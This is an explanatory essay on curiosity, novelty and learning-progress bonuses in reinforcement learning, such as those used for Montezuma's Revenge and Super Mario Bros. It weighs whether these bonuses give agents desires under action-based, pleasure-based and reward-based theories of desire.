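# Curiosity, novelty and empowerment bonuses: do they give artificial agents desires?

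## Reward, desire and appetite: the ideas needed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In most applications the reward tracks success at a task, such as points in a game. Some researchers add a bonus, unrelated to success, that the agent earns when it fails to predict an event, when it reaches a state it has rarely encountered, or when its actions give it a large influence over what happens next. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, trace the practice to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber used reinforcement learning to build what they call a facsimile of curiosity. The bonuses are named after human and animal motives. Whether the agents acquire anything like those motives depends partly on how the bonuses work and partly on what a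 desire is.

### A game with almost no points

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a pyramid of 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles. The player earns the first points by reaching a key in the first room, which takes about 300 frames of play according to *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022).

An agent learning this game works in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, here the picture on the screen, and chooses an action, here a movement of the joystick. The game then supplies the next picture and a reward, namely the points just scored, which is usually zero. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of present and future reward:

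G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later reward count for less. At γ = 0.99, a point of reward received 300 steps from now counts for about a twentieth of a point received now.

Most agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the return that follows from a given state or action. Barto (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that when an action raises the predicted return, the agent can strengthen its tendency to take that action without waiting for the reward. In backgammon, for example, an agent can learn to favor a good early move long before that move leads to a win.

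All of this requires some reward to start from. Until the agent has scored, its value estimates give it no reason to prefer one action to another. A common fallback is to act at random now and then, which may turn up a reward. This fails in Montezuma's Revenge because the first points come only after a long chain of correct moves that random play almost never produces. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites a standard agent of this type that still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

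A bonus fills the gap by giving the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The reward at each step becomes

r(t) = e(t) + β·i(t)

where e(t) is the task reward, i(t) is the bonus and β is a weight that the designer sets. With β at zero the agent is an ordinary one. With a large β the bonus can swamp the task, and a designer who drops e(t) altogether gets an agent that learns from the bonus alone.

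Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, built such a player for Montezuma's Revenge. Their bonus is high for screens unlike those the agent has already seen and shrinks as similar screens accumulate. They rescale the bonus to keep its size steady over training and combine it with the points. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. Agents that learned from the bonus alone, without the points, still found more than half the rooms, and 21 in one run. Their scores rose too, because getting into new rooms requires picking up keys, which earns points. The scores later fell because picking up an object brought little bonus once it had become routine, and nothing else gave the agent a reason to keep doing it.

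Burda and colleagues estimated future points and future bonuses with separate value functions, then added the two estimates. The points estimate stopped at the end of each game, since otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this for ever. The bonus estimate continued across games. To defend that choice, they compare the agent to Alice, who tries a risky manoeuvre in a video game to reach a suspected secret room because success would greatly satisfy her curiosity. The comparison helps explain the design, but it leaves open whether the agent has anything like Alice's motive. The technical name for the bonus, "intrinsic reward", tends to make this question easy to overlook.

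### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when a person does an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence", as Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define it. Oudeyer and Kaplan start from this definition in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* and complain that in robotics and machine learning "intrinsic" often means only "internal", in the sense that the reward arises inside the agent. In a third use, a reward is intrinsic if it does not measure success at the task the designer has in mind. The bonus for unfamiliar screens is intrinsic in this third sense because its formula does not include the score.

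Oudeyer and Kaplan use the example of a child doing homework to distinguish the first two meanings. A child who works to avoid punishment has an external motive, and the homework is a means to an end. A child who works because good marks may one day lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but the homework is still a means. Only a child who does the homework for fun is intrinsically motivated in the psychologists' sense.

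A bonus can also be intrinsic in the second and third senses without being so in the first. Suppose Burda and colleagues had left their bonus program running but set its weight to zero. The agent would still compute the bonus from its own past experience, and the bonus still would not depend on the game's score. But it would not affect what the agent learned or did, and nobody would take it as evidence that the agent wanted new screens for their own sake. The same can be true of a reward that does affect behavior. Suppose a student allows herself a chocolate for every unfamiliar page she reads. She gives herself the reward, and no teacher assigned the reading, but she may still read the pages only to get the chocolate.

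Andrew Barto and Satinder Singh have argued in several papers that the second meaning has another weakness, which is that it doesn't pick out any special class of rewards. An animal's own brain produces every reward signal the animal learns from, although textbook diagrams show the environment giving reward to the agent. As Barto and colleagues point out, even the signal for food depends on how full the animal is as well as on the food. A curiosity signal of Schmidhuber's type likewise depends on both an outside event and the agent's ability to predict it. Barto therefore advises picturing the "agent" in the diagrams as the component that learns from reward, rather than as a whole animal or robot. The part that issues the reward is inside the same animal or robot. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, reports a related puzzle that Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield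 call the paradox of reward. Nothing in nature awards points as a video game does, so the taste of an apple reaches the animal as just another sensation, and the animal has to assign it a value.

Barto treats the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic reward as one of degree, depending on how directly the rewarded behaviour served survival and reproduction in the evolutionary past. The third meaning is the useful one for artificial agents, because a designer can check it by reading the formula. The first meaning is about desire, and reading the formula is not enough to check whether it applies.

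### Three theories of desire

A person who wants tea tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it, and learns which cupboard it is in. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorts naturalistic theories by which of these effects (action, pleasure or reward-based learning) they treat as the essence of desire and which as normal consequences. Other theories include views on which to desire something is to see it as good, and views on which a desire is whatever shows enough of the usual signs.

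The action-based theory is the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In its usual form, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Someone can have this disposition without acting on it, as when they crave a mango but don't bother to go to the shop. The condition about belief excludes mere tics, such as a tendency to stutter, because people don't stutter in order to get something. Critics think the theory still counts too many things as desires. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across but takes no pleasure in it and can give no reason for it. The theory seems to imply that he wants radios to be on, which many philosophers think is wrong. The theory may also exclude some real desires, because people seem able to want things that no action could bring about,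 such as never to have been born. A defender can answer that these are wishes rather than desires, or that people still have a faint disposition to act in such cases.

The pleasure-based theory holds that desire is at its core a disposition to have certain feelings. Galen Strawson ties it to being pleased if the thing comes about and unhappy if it does not. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, defends a revised version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence. The revision is meant to handle cases like Charlotte, who longs to see an obscure sport again but would lose all interest the moment she learned that she was going to. Imagining seeing it pleases her, but believing that she was about to see it would not. On the pleasure-based theory, action usually accompanies desire but is not part of its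 nature, so a creature that could feel but never move might desire a great deal. Many philosophers think that satisfying a desire normally causes pleasure, and the main worry about the theory is that a cause cannot be the same thing as its effect.

Timothy Schroeder, later with Nomy Arpaly, proposed the reward-based theory. According to Arpaly and Schroeder (2014), in *In Praise of Desire*, to desire a state of affairs P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward". In their technical sense, a thing is a reward if it triggers a particular kind of learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains that the brain's reward system uses representations of the situation to work out how much reward to expect. It then compares this with the reward received and sends out a signal of the difference, which makes the preceding behaviour more or less likely next time. In one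 of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, an inexperienced dancer, Juan, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then he wanted the smile or something it stood for, such as her approval. He need not be thinking of it at the time, because a lasting desire consists in being organised so that the representation would produce the signal if it occurred. Much of the theory's appeal comes from neuroscience. Haas notes that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and defenders compare the discovery that desires are states of the reward system with the discovery that water is H2O. A drawback is that the theory allows a creature to desire sunny days without ever feeling glad of one or doing anything to bring one about. The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical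 Reviews raises a different doubt, that perhaps every desire needs the dopamine system in order to lead to action, while some desires, such as those that come from judging what would be best, are located elsewhere in the brain.

The third of these theories is the closest to reinforcement learning in its vocabulary, and it is the natural starting point for anyone who argues that a bonus gives an agent a desire. But similar vocabulary is weak evidence for that claim, because the theory requires the agent to represent what it desires, and a program can receive a number without representing what the number is for.

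### Basic desires, derived desires and appetites

Whichever theory is right, people want some things for their own sake and others as a means. Philosophers usually call the first kind of want an intrinsic desire, but "basic desire" is a safer name here because "intrinsic" already has other uses. A derived desire is a desire for something because it leads to something else one wants. One desire can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. A desire can also be for an instance of something one already wants, a less familiar relation that matters for novelty. If Alice has a basic desire to see new rooms, she wants to see the room behind a particular door as an instance of what she wants, not as a means to some further novelty.

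Reinforcement learning makes a similar distinction between reward and value. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high expected value because it leads to drinking. The reward-based theory of desire, as Schroeder states it, covers only the drinking. Haas proposes widening it to include derived desires, so that to desire something is to attach either reward or expected value to it, not necessarily consciously. Pober ties even basic desire to the reward expected rather than the reward received. His example is Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. If desire depends on what her reward system treats as a reward when it arrives, she arguably wanted frog legs before she had ever tasted them, whereas if it depends on prediction, she came to want them by tasting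 them. For an artificial agent, the choice determines whether to look for its desires in the reward formula or in its learned value function.

Psychologists once argued over the same distinction in animals. Clark Hull's drive theory, influential in the 1940s, held that all behaviour stems from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association. The motive to explore would then be derived, with an animal coming to like exploring because it has led to food. As Barto recounts, the evidence went against this. Under some conditions hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that exploring brings rewards. A learned reward also loses its effect unless it is occasionally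 paired with the original reward again, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without this. So the motive to explore looks basic in animals, even though it presumably evolved because exploring was useful.

Some basic desires are also appetites, which recur, grow with deprivation and fade once satisfied. Hunger is the standard case. In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, Matthen (2023) describes it as an underived desire to eat, which the body triggers when it has drawn on its stored energy and suppresses when it has taken in enough. Hunger gives the animal a motive to eat, and the animal can put off eating if something more pressing comes up, whereas shivering restores body temperature without any decision.

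Theorists disagree even about hunger. Patrick Butlin holds that hunger alters how rewarding food is and is not itself a desire. Schroeder takes it to be a passing desire that derives from a standing desire to keep the body's energy level steady, and he assigns the standing desire to the hypothalamus. Matthen replies that a desire is derived only if the subject reasons their way to it from another, and nobody reasons their way to being hungry. Not every basic desire comes and goes as hunger does. A parent's desire that a child should flourish is also basic, and it does not fade when the child has a good year.

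## Does a reward bonus give an agent a desire?

The reward-based theory of desire offers the shortest route from a bonus to a desire. The argument has three premises:

1. To have a basic desire for X is to have a reward system that represents X and uses that representation to produce a learning signal.
2. An agent with a bonus has such a reward system.
3. What the system represents as rewarding is novelty, learning or control, depending on the bonus.

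If all three are true, the agent has a basic desire for novelty, learning or control.

Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, argues in much this way about reinforcement learning programs in general. Tan's example is the actor-critic design, in which the policy is the actor and a value function, the critic, grades what the actor does. After each step the critic computes an error, which for an agent with a bonus is

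δ = e + β·i + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the return the critic predicted before the action, and V(s′) is the return it predicts from the new state. Suppose an agent in Montezuma's Revenge goes through a door into a room it has never entered. It scores no points, so e is 0, but the weighted bonus β·i is 0.5. The critic predicted 0.2 before the door and predicts 0.3 after it. With γ at 0.99, δ is about 0.6. Because δ is positive, the agent becomes more likely to go through the door next time. The bonus plays the same role here as the partner's smile in Arpaly and Schroeder's story of Juan the dancer.

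### Rival accounts of desire

Schroeder's main evidence for premise 1 comes from the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the actions, the pleasures and much of the thinking that go with desire, and that its own output is a form of learning. In people, then, the learning occurs together with the other features of desire. A program with a bonus has the learning and some of the action, but probably no pleasure. Evidence from brains cannot settle which of these features makes something a desire when only some of them are present.

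A variation on Quinn's radio man illustrates the difficulty. The original man has only an urge to turn radios on, and a defender of the reward-based theory can deny that he wants them on, since an urge need not involve a reward signal. In a footnote, Pober imagines adding the signal, so that the man's reward system responds in the right way whenever a radio comes on, while nothing else about him changes. An agent with a bonus is very like this man, so anyone who doubts that he wants radios on should also doubt that the agent wants novelty. The defender can reply that intuitions about such odd cases count for little against a good scientific theory. That is fair for human desire, but a program may not belong to the same scientific kind as a dopamine system.

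An action-based theorist will ask instead whether the agent does things because they lead to novelty. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks for the minimum requirements for acting. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, which counts a bird's pecking at red pellets as an action if the bird has learned to peck in response to an inner state that correlates with red pellets, and has learned this partly because of the correlation. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs from correctly labelled examples, meets the same conditions without pursuing anything. AlexNet's labels don't affect which photograph comes next, whereas a reinforcement learner's actions affect what it observes next, and its learning algorithm credits early actions for the later rewards they made possible. Butlin counts a system as an agent if a learning process sensitive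 to these effects of its actions explains what it does. An agent that learns from a bonus alone qualifies, because it can learn to cross a familiar room when the door on the far side leads to new ones.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that agents which use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". Planning of this kind matters here because the usual action-based theory of desire requires beliefs about means. A typical model-free agent, which has no world model, stores an estimate of how good each action is but no record of where the action leads, so it is hard to credit it with the belief that a door leads somewhere new. A planner that predicts an unfamiliar room behind the door, and picks the door because of that prediction, comes much closer to having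 that belief. So on the action-based theory, two agents with the same bonus can differ in whether they desire anything.

The pleasure-based theory is harder to satisfy. Tan answers that reward does not need pleasure. In a 1991 experiment by Lamb and colleagues, hospitalized heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes to earn a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless. They would not do this for salt water. In another experiment, rats ate eagerly when experimenters electrically stimulated their hypothalamus, but without the tongue movements and paw-licking that normally show enjoyment. These results suggest that wanting can occur without enjoyment. But the evidence that the addicts wanted the morphine is that they worked for it, so the experiment supports the action-based theory at least as well as the reward-based one.

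Some philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, rather than desire in terms of pleasure. Schroeder, for example, takes pleasure to represent a net increase in the satisfaction of one's desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that, on theories like this, software agents built on language models could feel pleasure if they represented how well the world was satisfying their desires, and that a slight design change might be enough. If desire does explain pleasure, a lack of pleasure is no evidence against a desire, because a simple agent could have a desire without the machinery for tracking whether it is satisfied. Defenders of the pleasure-based theory will reject this explanation, and facts about bonuses don't settle the disagreement.

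### Desire as expected reward

Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system but thinks premise 1 is wrong about which state. Arpaly and Schroeder place desire in the system's calculation of the reward received, while Pober's revised reward theory places it in the calculation of the reward expected. On his view, to desire P is for the reward system to expect P to be rewarding, and this expectation need not be a conscious belief.

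Pober's main argument is that a desire for juice has to be active before the juice arrives, or it could not cause anyone to go and get some. Schultz and colleagues (1992) gave monkeys apple juice for pressing a lever when a light blinked. At first the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when the juice came. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons fired at the light, and the juice produced no extra response because the monkeys expected it. Pober identifies the desire for juice with the lasting readiness to respond in this way to signs of juice. He adds the case of Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child, buys one as an adult with his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. If desire depended on the reward received, Homer would not have wanted the bar, which seems wrong.

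Arpaly and Schroeder considered this option and rejected it. They argue that a desire, unlike a prediction, cannot be true or false. Pober replies that this confuses what a state represents with what the person who has it should do with it. Someone may believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also want it to be. The belief and the desire have the same content, but if the day turns out grey, she should give up the belief, whereas the desire gives her a reason to change the weather if she can.

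In an agent with a bonus, the received reward is the bonus, and the expected reward is whatever the value function has learned from past bonuses. Premise 1 in its original form implies that the agent desires novelty at its first step, before it has learned anything. On Pober's version, it acquires the desire as it learns which sights come before a bonus. The two versions also have different implications when the value function is out of date. Addictive drugs cause the reward system to keep overestimating the reward to come. Pober counts the resulting surplus motivation as part of the addict's desire, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder do not. An agent that still heads for a door after the bonus behind it has dwindled is in a similar position. Valuing may involve more than either calculation can capture, as Aronowitz argues for humans and other animals in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*.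 The argument still works with Pober's amendment, since agents with a bonus do learn to expect it, but the amendment makes it more important to establish exactly what they expect.

### Where the reward system is

Premise 2 faces an engineering objection. The bonus usually comes from training code that runs beside the policy. The policy receives the picture on the screen and may never receive the bonus as an input. Designers often reduce β during training so that the agent ends up pursuing the task, and they can delete the bonus code once training is over. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* quotes, treats the calculation of reward as external to the agent, because reward defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

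The best reply draws on Barto's point that an animal's reward signals come from its own brain. People cannot change their taste for sugar at will either, but it is still their taste. On this reply, any desire would belong to the larger system made up of the policy, the value function and the bonus code. The fading of the bonus does not count against this, because a child's passion for dinosaurs was real even if it was gone by the age of ten. A weakness of this reply is that the larger system exists only during training, and people then use a smaller system without the bonus code.

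Butlin's account of agency is of limited help with the smaller system. He considers programs that engineers have "frozen" by stopping their learning and leaving the policy unchanged. He prefers to say that these programs are still agents, even though they can no longer learn, because whether an output is an action depends on the kind of history that produced it. By the same reasoning, a program trained merely to copy an agent's moves is not an agent, even if it behaves identically. This supports the claim that a frozen explorer acts, but a history of learning is not a reward system. Taken strictly, both versions of the reward-based theory imply that the frozen agent desires nothing, because nothing it meets can produce a learning signal any more. This is awkward, because a woman who lost the ability to learn from reward but still went to the fridge for juice would surely want juice. The natural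 repair is to say that desire is the learned expectation that guides choice, whether or not that expectation can still change. Premise 2 then holds for frozen agents that choose by consulting a value function.

### Computing novelty without representing it

Premise 3 is open to doubt because one thing can depend on another without representing it. A river's height at a bridge depends on the rainfall upstream, and a hydrologist can work out one from the other, but the river does not represent rain. Similarly, the learning rule in Burda and colleagues' agent would treat the bonus the same way if it came from a thermometer. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They compare reward to syntax in language, and say that it gets its meaning from the preferences it expresses between ways of behaving. Two reward functions with quite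 different numbers can express the same preferences. If Abel and Ho are right, calculating a reward from novelty does not show that the reward is about novelty.

Tan responds with a teleosemantic theory, on which a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In Dretske's example, a bird's inner state comes to represent red pellets because the state's correlation with them explains how it came to control pecking. A bonus meets a similar condition. Designers connected it to learning because it rises with unfamiliarity, whereas nobody put the river there to indicate rain. The theory also needs both a representation and a reward signal that it triggers. The formula allows the two to be separated, though one might object that a single number does both jobs. The bonus i registers how unfamiliar the screen is, and β·i is the reward given for it. If β is zero, i remains but the reward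 disappears.

This reply locates the representation of novelty in the bonus code, but the policy and the value function may not represent novelty at all. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains why that matters for agents that plan. Such an agent cannot use the reward function to find out how much reward an imagined future would bring. It has to use its learned value function, so the essay locates the agent's desires there. The reward signal only changes those desires, by a crude rule. When reward exceeds expectation, learning raises the value of whatever features of the situation the agent was representing at the time. If those were a dark doorway and a ladder, the agent comes to value doorways and ladders. Once these features predict the bonus well, the prediction error disappears and the agent has no further pressure to learn anything more abstract. The agent may therefore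 end up wanting things that have tended to accompany novelty, without wanting novelty itself.

Desires also need conditions of satisfaction. If Nora wants tea, there is a fact about whether owning a cup of tea would satisfy her or only drinking one, and whether tea next year would do. The things that might satisfy an agent with a bonus include new pictures, new places, new knowledge and the bonus itself. Some agents get stuck watching a screen of random noise, which suggests that an agent can get some of these things without the others. Premise 3 is the weakest of the three because it assumes that the agent is after whatever the designer says the bonus is for.

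### Reward as evidence

All versions of the argument so far assume that reward, received or expected, determines what the agent values. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, denies this for humans and other animals. He starts from two requirements. Whatever plays the role of reward in us should be simple enough for an inborn signal to supply, and it should be what we are ultimately trying to achieve. Inborn signals for food, sex and injury are simple enough, but they are not our ultimate aim. If they were, science and love would be mere means to triggering them, and the best life would consist in pressing a button that triggered them directly. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, can be ultimate aims, but they are too complex for an inborn signal to supply. They also raise the question of how anyone learns a new ultimate goal, since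 learning already needs something to aim at.

His solution is that reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value. The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, not to estimate facts about the retina. Likewise, a pleasant taste is evidence that the food is worth having. In the formal version, a parameter θ, which the agent never observes, fixes the basic value u of each step. The agent receives a signal o whose probability depends on θ, updates its beliefs about θ, and chooses the actions with the highest expected basic value. It doesn't need to calculate probabilities explicitly. In simple settings, ordinary learning from the error δ, with o in place of the reward, reaches the right values if o equals u on average. If the signal is systematically wrong, as when it tracks sugar but basic value lies in healthy eating, the agent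 learns the wrong values.

On this proposal, basic value need not exist outside the mind. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who lives for holiness. Kurt's estimates of how holy things are can explain everything he does, even if nothing is holy. The proposal also explains why a sensible person can refuse to press the button, because pressing it would create misleading evidence, which she can disregard as she would an optical illusion. In a forum comment posted as paul dfr, he adds that an agent unsure whether its reward signal is accurate would have reason to avoid irreversible actions.

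If de Font-Reaulx is right about people, nobody has a basic desire for novelty as such, and a thrill at something new is evidence that it was worth finding. Existing agents are different. He treats ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which the signal and the target coincide, and in Burda and colleagues' agent the weighted bonus is part of what training maximizes. But a designer could build an agent that treated the bonus as a fallible sign that a place is worth exploring. Such an agent might learn to disregard the bonus where it misleads, without anyone lowering β. It would need some other source of evidence about basic value, because an agent with only the bonus to go on could never discover that the bonus was biased.

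### Five behavioural tests

The formula for the bonus does not settle what an agent wants, so it makes sense to look at what the agent does. For example, we might propose that the agent wants new rooms.

One test is whether the agent will accept a loss to reach new places, as the rats did when they crossed the electrified grid. An experimenter could deduct points each time the agent opens a door. The agent needs time to learn about the deduction, because an agent acting from habit would keep opening doors at first and appear to accept the loss willingly.

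A second test varies how many points the agent must give up to enter the new room, to find the number at which it takes the points instead. Decision theorists have shown that enough choices of this kind reveal how strong each preference is. For an agent that maximizes e + β·i, however, that number follows from the β the designer chose, so passing this test mostly confirms that training worked.

Finding new means is a harder test. Suppose the agent has learned elsewhere what a rope does, and the experimenter now locks the door and hangs a rope beside a gap in the wall. A planner with a good world model can use the rope on its first attempt. A model-free agent would generally need to find the new route by chance and learn its value from scratch. An action-based theorist should care most about this test, because it shows whether the agent connects the action with its result.

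Psychologists use a fourth test, reward devaluation, to distinguish goals from habits. In Abel and Ho's example, the experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat stops visiting the old place after very little further training, this is evidence that it went there for the water. To run a similar test for novelty, an experimenter could show the agent, by some other route, everything behind one door. An agent that wants new rooms should then lose interest in that door but not in others, while an agent that has merely come to value doors will go through it as before.

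The last test is to remove the bonus and see whether the agent keeps exploring. If it does, Arpaly and Schroeder's view implies that the desire ended with the bonus and only its effects remain, while the repaired version of Pober's view implies that the learned expectation, and so the desire, is still there. The experimenter also has to withhold points, because an agent may explore only to get them. A comment on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* points out that exploration learned this way can look like curiosity even though the agent places no intrinsic value on it.

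Devaluation and removal are most informative together. An agent that wanted new rooms for their own sake would keep seeking them without the bonus and would still pass by a door whose contents it knew. Burda and colleagues' design makes it difficult for an agent to do both, because the bonus code holds the record of which screens are familiar. Without that code, the policy can still head for the kinds of places that used to earn a bonus, but it can't tell a new room from an old one unless it has its own memory.

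## Rewards for prediction error and learning

Testing whether an agent wants something requires a hypothesis about what it wants, and the formula for its bonus is the natural place to look for one. Designers have given the name "curiosity" to several formulas. Some reward an agent for failing to predict what happens next, some for getting better at predicting it, and some for revising its beliefs about how its world works. All of them rely on a world model, the part of the agent that learns to predict its observations.

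### Prediction error

Schmidhuber's first curious agent dates from 1990 and appeared in print the following year. Looking back on it, Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes two neural networks. A world model predicted the next observation from the history of observations and actions, and a controller chose the actions. Part of the controller's reward was proportional to the world model's error. A common way to write such a bonus is

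i(t) = ‖x̂(t+1) − x(t+1)‖²

where x(t+1) is the next observation and x̂(t+1) is the prediction. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared differences between them, taken pixel by pixel if the observation is a picture.

This reward tends to shrink as the agent learns. When the world model predicts the result of an action badly, the controller receives a reward and repeats the action. The repetition gives the world model more examples to learn from, so its predictions improve and the reward falls. The controller then moves on, which Schmidhuber compared to boredom. The scheme depends on the world model improving wherever it makes errors. It cannot learn to predict random events, so the agent can keep returning to them indefinitely.

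Ordinary scenery causes a similar problem. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where every leaf will be, so its pixel prediction error stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves don't affect it. They divide the sources of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, and things that it neither controls nor is affected by. A good bonus would reward the agent for prediction errors about the first two kinds and ignore the third, which includes the leaves.

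Their solution is to measure the prediction error on a summary of the picture. One network, the encoder, turns each picture into 288 numbers, called its features and written φ. A second network, the inverse model, takes the features of two successive pictures and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts both networks to improve the guess. When the agent steps left, the walls move right on the screen, so recording the walls' positions in the features helps identify the action. A leaf's position does not help identify the action, so training does not favor recording it.

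A third network, the forward model, receives the current features and the chosen action and predicts the next features, φ̂(t+1). The bonus is the size of its mistake:

i(t) = (η/2)·‖φ̂(t+1) − φ(t+1)‖²

where η is a scaling factor. All the networks learn at the same time. The same error is therefore something the forward model learns to reduce and something the policy learns to seek out.

Pathak and colleagues tested the bonus in a maze of nine rooms built from the shooting game Doom, where the only reward was one point for finding a vest. From the farthest starting room, a perfect player needed about 350 steps. An agent without a bonus never found the vest, and neither did one whose bonus measured error in raw pixels. The agent whose bonus was based on features achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, though there were only three runs of each method. In an easier version of the task, they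 tried random numbers in place of the bonus, and none of those agents reached the goal. This control shows that the reward has to depend on the agent's predictions to produce the exploration, and that extra reward alone is not enough.

They then trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to kill or dodge enemies. Their explanation is that a player who dies early sees only a small part of the game, where the bonus soon runs out. The agent got no further than a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. It always died there, so it never received any signal that the game continued on the other side. A child stuck at the same pit could want to know what was beyond it, but this agent was rewarded only for errors it had already made, and its policy had no obvious way to represent a place it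 had never reached.

### Playing without a score

Pathak then joined a much larger test of the same idea. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with two learning players, two robot simulations and two mazes. They used the game scores only to see how well the agents had done.

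They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded only for staying alive will reach a high score. Without this signal, death was just another event to predict. The agents still learned to avoid it, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well.

The study compared four ways of describing the picture to the world model. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. The features from Pathak's inverse model gave agents that outscored a randomly acting player in 75% of the Atari games. More surprisingly, features from a network with random, untrained connections did so in 70%. Burda and colleagues suggest that random features did well because they never change, which gives the world model a stable target, and because Atari pictures are simple. They also point out that the inverse model's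 features may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect, which could include Pathak's other driver.

The agent discovered 11 levels of Mario, found secret rooms and defeated bosses when 2,048 copies of the game ran in parallel. In Pong, agents that learned from curiosity controlled both paddles. Their rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, whereas a player who wanted to win would have tried to end them.

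Outscoring a random player is a low bar, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues attribute the successes to game design, since good games lead players onward by showing them new things as they succeed. In Breakout, knocking out bricks earns points and also leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Anyone watching the agent play might conclude that it wanted points, although points had never contributed to its reward. Its behaviour in Breakout can't show whether it is seeking points or surprise, because the same actions lead to both. Games in which surprising events don't go along with a higher score are more informative.

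### Learning progress

Schmidhuber had already seen in 1991 that error was the wrong thing to reward. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". An agent with that desire should seek out errors only where it can reduce them. The corresponding bonus is

i(t) = E(t) − E′(t)

where E(t) is the world model's error about an event, and E′(t) is the error that the model makes about the same event after learning from it.

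His second design estimated this by adding a confidence network, which judged how reliable the world model was in each situation. The world model made its prediction, the controller acted, and the world model learned from the result. The confidence network then revised its estimate, and the controller's reward was the change in estimated reliability. Schmidhuber tried the design in an artificial world of 100 states, some of which responded predictably and some at random. The world model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. He did not report a comparison with his first design, so the experiment is clearer evidence for directed exploration than for rewarding progress instead of error.

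Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that comparing errors before and after a single event is sensitive to chance and works only for slow learners. A world model that memorizes whatever it has just seen appears to make excellent progress after any event, even a random one, because its error about that event drops to zero.

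Comparing the average error over the last few minutes with the average before that also fails as a measure of learning. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its errors drop from large to almost nil, so it gets a large reward, although it has learned nothing about the leaf or the wall. A robot with this bonus would be drawn to switching between activities and would neglect the activities themselves.

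To measure progress properly, the robot has to compare like with like, and nobody has told it which situations are alike. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner had their robot work this out as it went along. At first it treats all its experience as one region. When a region contains too many examples, the program splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each region R has its own predictor and its own record of past errors, and the bonus is

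i(t) = (earlier average error in R) − (recent average error in R)

The leaf and the wall would eventually fall into different regions, and turning from one to the other would no longer produce any reward. The researchers put a physical robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. It began with situations that were easy to learn and moved on to harder ones, an order nobody had programmed, and it avoided situations where it could learn nothing.

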